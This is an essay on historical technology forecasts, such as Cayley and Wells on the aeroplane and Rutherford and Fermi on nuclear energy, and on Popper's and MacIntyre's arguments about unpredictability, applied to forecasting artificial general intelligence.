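# Failed technology forecasts and what they show about predicting artificial general intelligence

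## The toolmaker analogy and the four questions in a technology forecast

Technology forecasting means predicting what devices people will build, when they will build them and what will follow. Much of it now concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People disagree about how much to trust these forecasts, and one argument for not trusting them at all starts with an analogy about a maker of stone tools.

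Someone in the Stone Age chips a flake off a cobble to cut meat. The same line of toolmaking, carried on for more than two million years, leads to missiles and drones. As an argument about AGI, this thought experiment has three steps:

1. The toolmaker could not foresee modern warfare.
2. We stand to AGI as the toolmaker stood to modern warfare.
3. So we cannot foresee what AGI will be, when it will come or what it will do.

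Similar arguments are common. Freethink's *We are spectacularly bad at predicting the future* opens with Albert Einstein's doubts about nuclear energy in 1934 and goes on to claim that nobody knows what will come of AI. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of nuclear power as "moonshine" and compares that uncertainty with our own. These cases differ from the toolmaker's because Einstein and Rutherford knew of the idea of nuclear energy and misjudged it, whereas the toolmaker had no idea of a missile and made no forecast. Some philosophers hold that nobody can predict an invention before someone has thought of it, which would make step 1 true of every invention. Step 2 faces a different objection. In an Astral Codex Ten discussion comparing today's AI to gunpowder and AGI to the fission bomb, one reader argued that a big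 pile of gunpowder will never invent a bomb, while a big enough neural network might invent a better neural network.

Arguments about AI rely heavily on historical comparisons like these. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the dispute over whether AGI will be a transformative technology, one that changes how most people live, work or fight, as farming, steam power and nuclear weapons did. It concludes that the two sides disagree less about the machines than about how technological change has happened and will happen.

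Step 3 also combines four separate questions: whether a technology is possible, when it will arrive, what form it will take and what effects it will have. The toolmaker had no answer to any of them. People who have made actual forecasts usually do better on some of these questions than on others, and the aeroplane is a good example because so many people tried to forecast it.

### Four questions about the aeroplane

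In 1809 the English baronet George Cayley answered all four questions in *On Aerial Navigation*. He reduced flight to the mechanical problem of making a surface support a weight by applying power against the resistance of the air. He calculated that a sail of 200 square feet, tilted six degrees to its path and moving at 35 feet per second, would hold up a man and machine weighing 200 pounds together if something pulled it forward with a force of about 21 pounds. This was the basic design of a fixed-wing aircraft, and he was right that people could build one. He expected it to carry families and their goods at 20 to 100 miles per hour and to open a new era in society, which was fairly accurate. But he was "perfectly confident" that it would come soon, and the Wright brothers did not make their first powered flight until December 1903, 94 years later.

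Cayley was too confident, because by his own figures the steam engine he sketched could not have lifted itself. It would weigh 163 pounds per horsepower, counting coal and water for an hour, but at the angle and speed he chose, one horsepower holds up only about 150 pounds. He had two possible solutions: a flatter wing, which needs less thrust, and a lighter engine driven by the sudden combustion of "inflammable powders or fluids". The second is an internal combustion engine, which the Wrights did use. The example Cayley knew of ran on oil of tar, but its makers gave it up because it cost about eight times as much to run as steam. He was also encouraged by reports that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had raised himself into the air on wings. The reports left out that a balloon was carrying most of Degen's weight.

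According to Aerosociety Heritage, Cayley later decided that heavier-than-air flight was a long way off and turned to airships. By 1843 he thought winged machines were better suited to short trips, perhaps serving the airship as a boat serves a ship, according to a passage quoted in Wonders of World Aviation. So he became more accurate about when heavier-than-air flight would arrive, but less accurate about what form aircraft would take.

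The novelist H. G. Wells made nearly the opposite mistakes. In *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, Wells (1902) expected a successful aeroplane "long before the year A.D. 2000, and very probably before 1950". He thought armies would take it up at once, and that the side with command of the air would see everything and drop explosives on an enemy who saw nothing. He was broadly right about all of this but wrong about the machine, which he described as a row of gas-bags that contracted like the swimming-bladder of a fish, hung over a car that spread out into wings, with a steel ram for slashing enemy balloons. He also did not yet see how much flying would matter outside war. Slowik (2023), in *The Future of the Air*, a thesis on Wells and aviation, places *Anticipations* among Wells's pessimistic treatments of flight and notes that he later came to see aviation as the most consequential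 invention of the century.

Around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that we can't estimate how hard human-level AI will be to achieve because we don't know what the technology will look like. If that holds for technology generally, nobody who is ignorant of an invention's form can say anything useful about its date. Yet Cayley, who got the form right, missed the date by most of a century, and Wells gave a date that held even though he got the form badly wrong. Wells pointed to the work of experimenters such as Samuel Langley, Otto Lilienthal and Octave Chanute, and thought that few people who knew it would doubt that success was coming. Two cases don't refute Brooks, and Wells's bound of "before 1950" was loose enough to be easy to meet. Still, they suggest that visible progress can help forecasters estimate a date when they don't know the design.

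Even people who are building a machine can be wrong about when it will work. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that about two years before he flew, a dejected Wilbur Wright said powered flight would take a thousand years.

### Definitions, horizons and probabilities

AGI is harder to recognise than an aeroplane in flight, and the choice of definition can move the forecast date by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* defines it as a system that can do all the cognitive tasks that humans can. Stuart Armstrong, in an older paper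 from Oxford, asked for a machine of "human-comparable cognitive performance", which doesn't specify the range of tasks to compare.

Sarma and colleagues give an example from one large survey of AI experts. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stayed the same, framing the question differently could shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

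Two further problems with definitions can make a forecast harder to check. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) argues that "general intelligence" stops being well defined once models use tools, because the ability then belongs to the model and its tools together. On this view, testing such a model without tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. Two graders could therefore disagree about whether the same system was AGI. The other problem is a definition that settles the argument in advance. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Benedict Evans points out that people who define AGI as a new life form and then presume it could break out of any controls have assumed the danger they are arguing for.

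The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. For Wells, writing in 1901 about 1950, it was 49 years. Researchers differ widely in how far ahead they will forecast. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) collects several of their statements. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, refused to forecast more than five years ahead. At the end of 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a probability distribution for human-level AI with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028, a horizon of 14 to 17 years.

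Legg's distribution was log-normal, a lopsided curve whose long tail of late dates pulls the mean later than the peak. If the curve starts in 2011, the mean and the peak determine the rest of it, and they imply about an even chance of human-level AI by 2027 and about one chance in twenty that it comes after 2040. Unlike a single date, a forecast in this form shows how surprised the forecaster would be by any given outcome.

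Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match the results. If she gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 of them should happen. If 60 happen, what she calls 10% is really 30%. Nobody can assess calibration from a single forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) names an event, a date and a probability, which is more than most predictions offer. But if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, the paper's defenders could still reply that unlikely things sometimes happen.

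A grader can penalize a forecast using the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 if the event fails to happen and 0.98 if it happens. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Averaging these penalties separates good forecasters from merely confident ones, but it requires many forecasts whose dates have passed. Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks such forecasts for AGI.

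A base rate is how often something happens in a whole class of cases. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, graded the dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* and found about 80% at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". The base rate of outright failure in that book was therefore about one in five. If the book held 50 predictions, a critic could list only the ten failures and make Wells look like a poor forecaster. That would be a selection effect, a distortion that comes from choosing cases because they support a point. Crabtree's 80% also calls for some caution because it covers one book by one author and includes predictions that were only partly right.

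### What counts as a forecast, and when it has failed

A forecast that can be scored names an event and a date, and preferably a probability. Many statements that people quote as predictions about AI do not name both an event and a date.

A scenario gives people something to plan against. *AI 2027*, for example, is a detailed story about the coming years of AI development with two endings. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a hostile commentary, describes them as "Slowdown", in which safety regulation leads to a beneficent AGI, and "Race", in which humanity goes extinct. The two endings cannot both happen, so it makes no sense to mark the story wrong because one of them didn't. Sarma and colleagues compare scenarios to defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible attack that would matter a great deal, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Any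 dated claims in a scenario can still be scored in the usual way.

Wells made much the same distinction in 1902. He called his book a "sincerely intended forecast" and complained that earlier writers had nearly always put their forecasts into fiction, which has to be concrete and "permits of no open alternatives". But his own pages on air power turn into a scene of marksmen in 1950 watching a duel overhead, and a grader has to decide how much of it he meant as prediction.

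Passing remarks cause more trouble, because they are short and quotable. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said that an AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, or perhaps thousands, and added that he didn't know. No event in this century could count for or against that. Other remarks come second-hand. Histories of the field report that the AI pioneer John McCarthy set out in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Open Philanthropy (2016) traces the story to a book that the roboticist Hans Moravec published 25 years later, in 1988. Moravec described this as a goal, and people sometimes set goals they don't expect to reach.

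How a proper forecast can fail depends on what the forecaster committed to. A forecast that something will never happen fails if it happens. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* gives the example of a 1920 *New York Times* editorial that ruled out spaceflight because nothing can push against a vacuum. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date fails if the date passes without it. The same paper cites Elon Musk, who has claimed repeatedly since 2015 that full self-driving is a year or two away. If the date is loosely worded, a grader needs to settle what it means before the result is known. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2024 that AGI would be a reality in "5 years, give or take". A grader who waits until 2029 to decide how much leeway that allows will be tempted to base the decision on whether AGI has arrived.

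The word "soon" is worse. Cayley used it, as did the inventor Hudson Maxim, who wrote around 1910 that flying would very soon be as safe as motoring was then. Sunday Magazine's *Hudson Maxim On "A Coming War Of Aeroplanes"* reprints part of the piece, in which he also imagined guests in 2010 thinking little of a flight from Chicago to attend a banquet. This second prediction had a date, and it held up.

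A forecast can also be right on one of the four questions and wrong on another, which a single verdict of right or wrong hides. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* reviews Arthur C. Clarke's predictions of personal radios, translating machines, limited AI and efficient electric storage. It rates them as decently accurate, though with some hesitation about electric storage, and adds that two of the four came far behind schedule. Clarke was right about what was possible but, for those two, wrong about when. In 1640 John Wilkins described a flying machine large enough to carry several men with their food and goods for trade, in a passage that Aviation Quotations reproduces. He was right that such a machine was possible and right about one of its uses, but he gave no date, so his timing can't be judged.

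## Whether an invention can be predicted before anyone has the idea of it

Wilkins, Cayley and Wells all had the idea of a flying machine before anyone could build one, but the Stone Age toolmaker had no idea of a missile. If such ignorance is unavoidable, even careful forecasters will always miss inventions that nobody has thought of yet. The philosopher Karl Popper believed he could prove something close to this.

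### Popper's argument

Popper was arguing against historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws or patterns that show where it is heading. His best-known target was Karl Marx, who thought capitalism had to give way to socialism. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper admitted that the book itself had shown only that historicism was a poor method. He had since found what he considered a refutation. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets it out in five steps, which amount to this:

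1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. We cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails, because it needs such a theory.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus relied on the science of his day and couldn't know what people would later learn about producing food and managing land. Inventions he couldn't foresee made his forecast wrong, even though he wasn't trying to predict an invention.

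Popper's short argument for step 2 is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because if we could, we would already know it today. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, applies this to the internet. If someone in 1957 had known clearly what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

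Popper accepted that this wasn't a logical proof, but he said he had one and published it in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. It concerns what he called a scientific predictor, either a person or a calculating machine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, Popper held that no such predictor can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and that therefore no society can predict its own future knowledge.

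A computer trying to predict its own results shows the basic difficulty. Suppose that on Monday it tries to predict the result of a calculation that it will finish on Friday. It has to do the calculation to get the result. If it finds a shortcut and finishes on Tuesday, it has produced the result early, and otherwise the prediction comes too late. A faster machine could get the result first, but Popper's conclusion is about everything a society knows, and the faster machine is part of the society.

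Still, people can know a lot about a result before they have it. Someone who programs a computer to find the first prime number above a trillion knows in advance that the answer will be odd. She also knows that primes of that size are about 28 apart on average, because the average gap near a number is roughly the number's natural logarithm. So she can be about 97% confident that the answer, which is 1,000,000,000,039, lies within 100 of a trillion. But she can't name the number without finding it, and Popper's proof, if it works, rules out only that kind of prediction.

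McDonough leaves the proof aside and traces step 2 to Popper's view that the world isn't fully determined. Popper contrasted clocks, which are regular enough to predict, with clouds, which aren't, and thought the world was mostly clouds. This supports a weaker conclusion, because predictability is a matter of degree. McDonough suggests that economists might predict the effects of a precisely specified stimulus over the next few years, but not ten years ahead and certainly not fifty. If technology is similar, forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, but short-range ones can still be useful.

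### Objections to the argument

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* disputes step 2. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and don't know now, so we have none of it simply by definition. The article compares him to a professor who warns students that they won't know some of the answers on an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't establish that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's definition doesn't establish that people will discover anything we couldn't have predicted.

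He needs that further claim to reach step 3. The article accepts it because earlier generations learned an enormous amount that nobody had anticipated. But this historical evidence can't support Popper's claim that prediction is impossible "for strictly logical reasons". It makes large surprises very likely, but doesn't show how many there will be or which forecasts they will prove wrong.

Popper's own argument assumes that new knowledge will go on shaping history as it always has, which is a forecast based on a long-running trend. He warned historicists against making such forecasts because a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, whereas a scientific law holds universally. His forecast is a very safe one, but if he can make it, other people can also make cautious forecasts from trends, provided they say which conditions have to continue.

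McDonough objects instead that step 1 is about human knowledge in general, while step 2 is only about scientific knowledge. The argument therefore doesn't rule out predictions like those of the historian Oswald Spengler, who claimed an intuitive sense of a culture's destiny that new science wouldn't change. This objection doesn't help technology forecasters, because technology depends on scientific knowledge. McDonough agrees that Popper is probably right about things like building a better steam engine.

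Popper claimed less than step 3 suggests. In the same preface he wrote that he had ruled out predicting history only insofar as new knowledge might affect it. He also accepted conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that scientists turn these into unconditional predictions by adding a statement that the conditions for X are in place. Astronomers can do this for eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive.

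Cayley's calculations about flight fit this account well. They support the correct prediction that a winged machine can lift itself if someone builds a light enough engine. To predict when this would happen, he also had to know when someone would build the engine, and he was guessing about that.

### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre sets the argument in the Stone Age in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Someone predicts that people will invent the wheel, and a companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a round object that turns on an axle, and in doing so he invents it. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, which summarises the chapter, calls this kind of invention "radical conceptual innovation". It is the first of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The others are decisions that people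 haven't made yet, people's attempts to outguess one another, and pure chance.

MacIntyre was mainly attacking managers and officials whose authority rests on the supposed predictive power of social science. He had already argued in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events don't have. Morrison rejected this in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?* (1972), pointing out that if MacIntyre were right, there could never be any social science. By the time of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre accepted that people could predict quite a lot. Dallas Baptist University's outline of the book, *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, lists scheduled behaviour, statistical regularities and the regular workings of nature and society among the things he thought people could predict.

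The wheel is a convenient example for MacIntyre because a good description of a wheel is most of what you need to make one. Even then, somebody has to cut the parts so that they turn freely under a load. More complicated devices can take a very long time to build after someone has the idea, as Cayley's aircraft did. "Invent" can mean either to think of something or to get it working. MacIntyre's argument applies only to the thinking, but someone who asks when people will fly wants to know when a machine will work.

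A defender of MacIntyre could fairly reply that Cayley already had the idea, so his case doesn't show whether we can predict inventions that nobody has thought of. But then MacIntyre's argument applies to a forecast only if the invention depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about risk, retells the story of the wheel and connects it with a rule of probability called the law of iterated expectations. The rule says that if you expect to expect something later, you already expect it now. More precisely, your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that next year's experiments will leave you 90% sure that a new engine will work, and a 70% chance that they will leave you only 10% sure. Then you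 should be 34% sure now, because 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The rule does mean that you can't know which way your opinion will move on average, since if you knew, you would have moved it already. But it also gives you a definite probability today, before you have any of the results. So it doesn't fit well with the wheel story, at least if that story is supposed to show that we can say nothing.

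### Forecasting without the design

A functional description specifies what a device would do but not how it would work. Someone tired of dragging a carcass home could predict that people will one day have something that carries loads without dragging, even if he had never thought of a wheel. The Mises Wire article mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. H. G. Wells similarly predicted atomic bombs in 1914. Researchers' definitions of AGI are also functional descriptions, since they specify what the system can do but not how it does it.

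Describing an invention only by its function makes the prediction vague. "Something that carries loads without dragging" fits a cart, but it also fits a boat and a donkey. So the forecaster could be right without knowing whether people would end up using carts, boats or donkeys, or what roads and harbours they would need.

It would be unfair to mark down a forecaster who lived before the wheel for failing to predict "the wheel" in particular. In *Novelty, Invention, Change*, the archaeologist van der Leeuw criticises projecting modern concepts into the past to look for their origins. Most technologies have changed so much since they first appeared that people at the time would not have thought of them in our terms, so a forecast can describe something real without matching the category that people later put it in.

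Some inventions are too far in the future to describe even by their function, because the function makes sense only after other inventions. The toolmaker could have wished for a weapon that kills from farther away, as a missile does, but not for a device that jams the enemy's radio, since he had no idea of radio. A great many inventions that depend on earlier ones in this way can appear in two million years, and far fewer in fifty, though the number also depends on how fast people invent things.

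Physical laws also let us predict limits on devices that nobody has thought of. Popper's own philosophy of science supports this, because he held that every genuine scientific theory forbids certain events. By the 1850s physicists knew that a heat engine can turn only a limited share of its heat into work, and that the limit depends on its operating temperatures. If the engine takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives off the rest at 300, the limit is 1 − 300/600, or half. A physicist in the 1850s couldn't have designed the steam turbine or the diesel engine, which came decades later, but could have correctly predicted that no such engine would exceed the limit.

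Such predictions are reliable only if the forecaster applies the law correctly. The 1920 *New York Times* editorial on spaceflight, for example, got the physics wrong. Physical laws are also better evidence that an invention is impossible than that someone will build it, because many physically possible machines will never be built.

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a discovery without knowing what it will be or which project will make it. Suppose that one in ten research projects of a certain kind has succeeded in the past, and that laboratories are now running 20 more. If the new projects resemble the old ones and are independent of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

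Taleb would object that the most important events don't resemble earlier ones. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, he defines a Black Swan as an event that has an extreme impact, that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, and that people explain afterwards as if it had been predictable. If an invention is a Black Swan, there are no earlier successes to count. He also claims that almost no important technology came from design and planning.

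The aeroplane fits that claim poorly, since Cayley described its basic design on paper and the Wrights set out to build a flying machine. Taleb himself says that whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer, and that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the attackers. By the same reasoning, the Wrights' flight could have been a Black Swan for most newspaper readers in 1903 but not for people who had followed the work of Langley, Lilienthal and Chanute.

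His examples also mix different kinds of surprise. They include the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet. Investors in 1987 already knew what a crash was and were surprised by the timing of this one, so the wheel argument can't explain their surprise.

### Which of the four questions the argument affects

The argument is strongest against predictions of an invention's form. Describing in detail what an unknown device will look like and how it will work means designing it, and Popper and MacIntyre are right that nobody can do this before somebody has thought of it. A forecaster can still guess, as Wells did with his gas-bags.

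It is much easier to judge whether an invention is possible than to predict the idea behind it, because forecasters can use physical laws and examples in nature. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone knew how to build an aeroplane, and human brains show that general intelligence is possible.

The date is harder to predict, because it can depend on how many ideas are missing. If a device needs one new idea, and people have a 5% chance of finding it in any given year, they have a 64% chance of finding it within 20 years. If the device needs two such ideas, and people can start looking for the second only in the year after they find the first, the chance of finding both falls to 26%. A forecaster who doesn't know the design may not know whether it needs one idea or two. That uncertainty should widen the range of dates, but the forecaster can still give a range.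 Visible progress can narrow it, as it seems to have done for Wells.

Some people have tried to avoid the problem by predicting a direction without a date. Jordan (1963) reports in *Philosophy and Ideology* that the Marxist theorist Nikolai Bukharin thought social science could predict where society was going but not when it would get there, because Marxists didn't know the speed of social processes. Bukharin was open about this limit, but a forecast without a date can never fail.

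Inventions that nobody has thought of yet also make effects harder to predict, because the effects of one invention depend on others. Malthus went wrong for this reason, and someone who foresaw the car could go wrong in the same way if they didn't foresee the inventions that people would later combine with it.

Even if a forecaster knew every future design, the effects would still be hard to predict, partly because people react to forecasts. McDonough points out that when Marx published his account of capitalism's flaws, he gave capitalists a chance to fix them and avoid the revolution he predicted. Taleb similarly argues that if people had taken the risk of the September 11 attack seriously the day before, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attack would not have happened.

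In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), the philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with much of MacIntyre's 1972 essay but thought MacIntyre could make his case without relying on unpredictability. He thought many human events are unpredictable for a more general reason, which is that the way people interpret themselves is part of what makes those events what they are. An army that sees itself as a cavalry force, for example, might use its first aeroplanes only for scouting, while another with identical machines builds a bomber fleet. A forecaster who knew only the aeroplane's design couldn't tell which of these to expect.

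## Experts who denied flight and nuclear energy shortly before they arrived

Ernest Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright all knew which invention they were talking about, so MacIntyre's argument about the wheel doesn't apply to them. They also knew more about the subject than almost anyone alive. Yet Rutherford and Fermi spoke against nuclear energy, and Wright against flight, less than ten years before each first worked. Fermi and Wright made them work themselves.

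Two writers on the dangers of AI have helped popularize these stories. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses them to argue that a major invention often still looks decades away five years before it appears, even to the scientists closest to it. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a milder lesson in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He thinks confident dismissals by eminent scientists should make us more skeptical of a technology, but that we shouldn't "bet our lives against it". Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, largely agreed with both of them, but after re-examining the stories he thought each was weaker evidence than they had made it sound. Several readers disagreed with him in the comments.

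### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, gave a talk in Leicester about changing one element into another. Reports differ about what he called "moonshine" in that talk. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal *Nature*, says it was any expectation of getting power from such changes. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a narrower version, in which he was dismissing the claim that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". A 1939 biography quotes him on controlling atomic energy on a commercial scale: "we are not likely ever to be able to do so".

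The narrow version was true, since nobody could use atomic energy in 1933, but it wasn't a forecast. The version in the biography was, and nuclear power stations had proved it wrong by the end of the 1950s. In New Zealand, where Rutherford grew up, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved hopes of using atomic energy to be moonshine, and left out the qualification about present means and knowledge.

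Rutherford had good reasons for his pessimism. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, a lot for a single atom, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experiment would use roughly six million times as much energy as it released.

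Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a newspaper and thought about it as he walked around London. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that, while crossing the road at a traffic light, he realized that if an element released two neutrons after absorbing one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them and no energy is needed to accelerate each one. If every neutron produces two more, 80 doublings turn one neutron into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

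Ord says that Szilard had his idea about neutrons "the very next morning". *Anniversary*, an article from the American Nuclear Society, also gives the next day, but places his crossing of the road in the afternoon. Szilard didn't name a day. Badash and colleagues say that he first took Rutherford a different scheme, which used charged particles, and that Rutherford threw him out of his office. They date the neutron idea after that meeting, which would make the next day very unlikely.

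Leo Szilard was still a long way from a reactor when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, because he didn't know of any element that could sustain one. He first favored beryllium because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and he later tested indium. He patented the chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, since he had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs and knew the reaction might make them possible. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium, which physicists soon named fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his request.

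Yudkowsky compares Rutherford with AI researchers who feel that AGI must be far away because they have to work so hard to get anything out of today's systems. Physicists in 1933 split atoms by a laborious method, and they may have judged the future by it. Yudkowsky describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from "atomic fission", but nobody discovered fission until 1938, so the mistake makes Rutherford look worse than he was.

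Aird's main objection is that Rutherford provoked the discovery. Ord admits in a footnote that the speech annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had called impossible. Aird thought this made the error less surprising, because the idea wasn't otherwise about to appear. One commenter replied that it makes technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to set off the discovery. The commenter added that if dismissals regularly had this effect, the greatest dangers would come from whatever experts dismissed most firmly. Aird accepted much of this but doubted that forecasts backfire often enough to outweigh experts' weak tendency to be right.

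Rutherford's provocation of Szilard probably matters less than either side assumed. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission while following up Fermi's experiments on uranium, not Szilard's idea. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau said in 1934 that if somebody found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set". A group in Paris, working independently of Szilard, reported neutrons from fission in March 1939. If Rutherford had kept quiet, Szilard might have gone into biology as he planned, but somebody would very likely have found the chain reaction soon after the discovery of fission.

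Aird also discusses the suggestion, which Ord mentions in the same footnote, that Rutherford was hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. There is a little evidence for this. Around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But Badash and colleagues also quote a letter in which he told an old friend, whom he had no need to mislead, not to worry about atomic disintegration and added, "I sleep quite soundly at nights". And in a public lecture in January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could produce them using little energy, which he would hardly have said if he were trying to hide the route to a bomb.

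Ord answers that if leading authorities were concealing their views, we still could not trust what they say in public. Aird accepts this only where experts have a plausible motive to hide what they think.

### Fermi's ten percent

By late January 1939 physicists knew that neutrons split uranium, but they didn't know whether the split released more neutrons that could keep the process going. Szilard, by then in New York, thought it very likely. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Fermi, who had recently moved from Italy to Columbia University, to keep the subject secret because it might lead to bombs. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium emitted neutrons and that someone could then make a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi thought that was far too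 high to call remote if people might die of it.

In early 1939 Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility. About a month later, on 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn took one afternoon to detect the neutrons that could sustain such a reaction. On 2 December 1942, three years and ten months after his remark, Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

Ord writes in his main text that Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility and was overseeing one four years later. He gives Fermi's 10% estimate only in a footnote. Yudkowsky states the estimate in reverse, writing that Fermi was 90% confident a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. He also believes Fermi said a year later that nuclear power, if possible at all, was fifty years off, but he admits he didn't keep the citation, so that remark is weak evidence.

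Aird thinks Fermi may not have made a forecasting error. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance do sometimes happen, and this could have been one of them. If so, Fermi's mistake was to call a 10% chance "remote" when speaking to people who would take the word to mean something far smaller. Fermi also gave no date. He was judging whether a chain reaction was possible, so it's misleading to quote him as if he had said it was a long way off.

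This one outcome is modest evidence that Fermi was poorly calibrated, though it can't settle the question. If the things he called 10% likely happened half the time, the outcome was five times as probable as it would have been if he were well calibrated. The evidence is weaker if people tell the story only because of how it ended.

One commenter pointed out in reply to Aird that a correct forecast in misleading words leaves the listener as badly informed as a wrong one. If experts who privately put the odds at 10% say "remote" in public, nobody can learn from them whether a technology is close. Aird suggests asking for a number, as Rabi did, though he concedes that experts often won't give one about AGI. The same commenter thought the exact number was a distraction, because four years before the reactor, one of the best-informed people in the world lacked most of the information he needed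 to tell whether it was possible. That would be true whether he had said 10% or 0.001%.

Fermi could perhaps have made a better forecast from the evidence he had. A heavy nucleus needs more neutrons per proton than a lighter one. The common form of uranium has about 1.59, while ordinary barium, which Hahn and Strassmann found among the fission products, has about 1.46. The fragments therefore start with too many neutrons and are likely to release some. Szilard saw this as soon as he heard about fission, and Robert Oppenheimer suggested it within minutes of seeing the evidence.

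But a chain reaction also requires the released neutrons to reach other uranium nuclei before something else absorbs them. Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, at first reasoned that if a chain reaction were possible, the uranium deposits in the ground could not still be there. Given the arguments on both sides, an estimate of 10% looks too low but not foolish.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, says Fermi reconsidered after Rabi's retort, but in Szilard's account he and Fermi kept disagreeing. Both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi did agree for a while in March to hold back publication, but by then he had seen the neutrons that fission releases.

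### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901, two years before the Wrights' first powered flight, he had told his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years". Ord and Yudkowsky both report this forecast, and Ord quotes the speech in a footnote.

Aird points out that Wright told this story himself, seven years later and after he had succeeded. Wright might have invented the remark because it makes the achievement sound more remarkable, misremembered it, or said it in frustration without meaning it as an estimate. Even if he meant it, he said it once, in private, to his brother, so it tells us little about the forecasts that experts publish.

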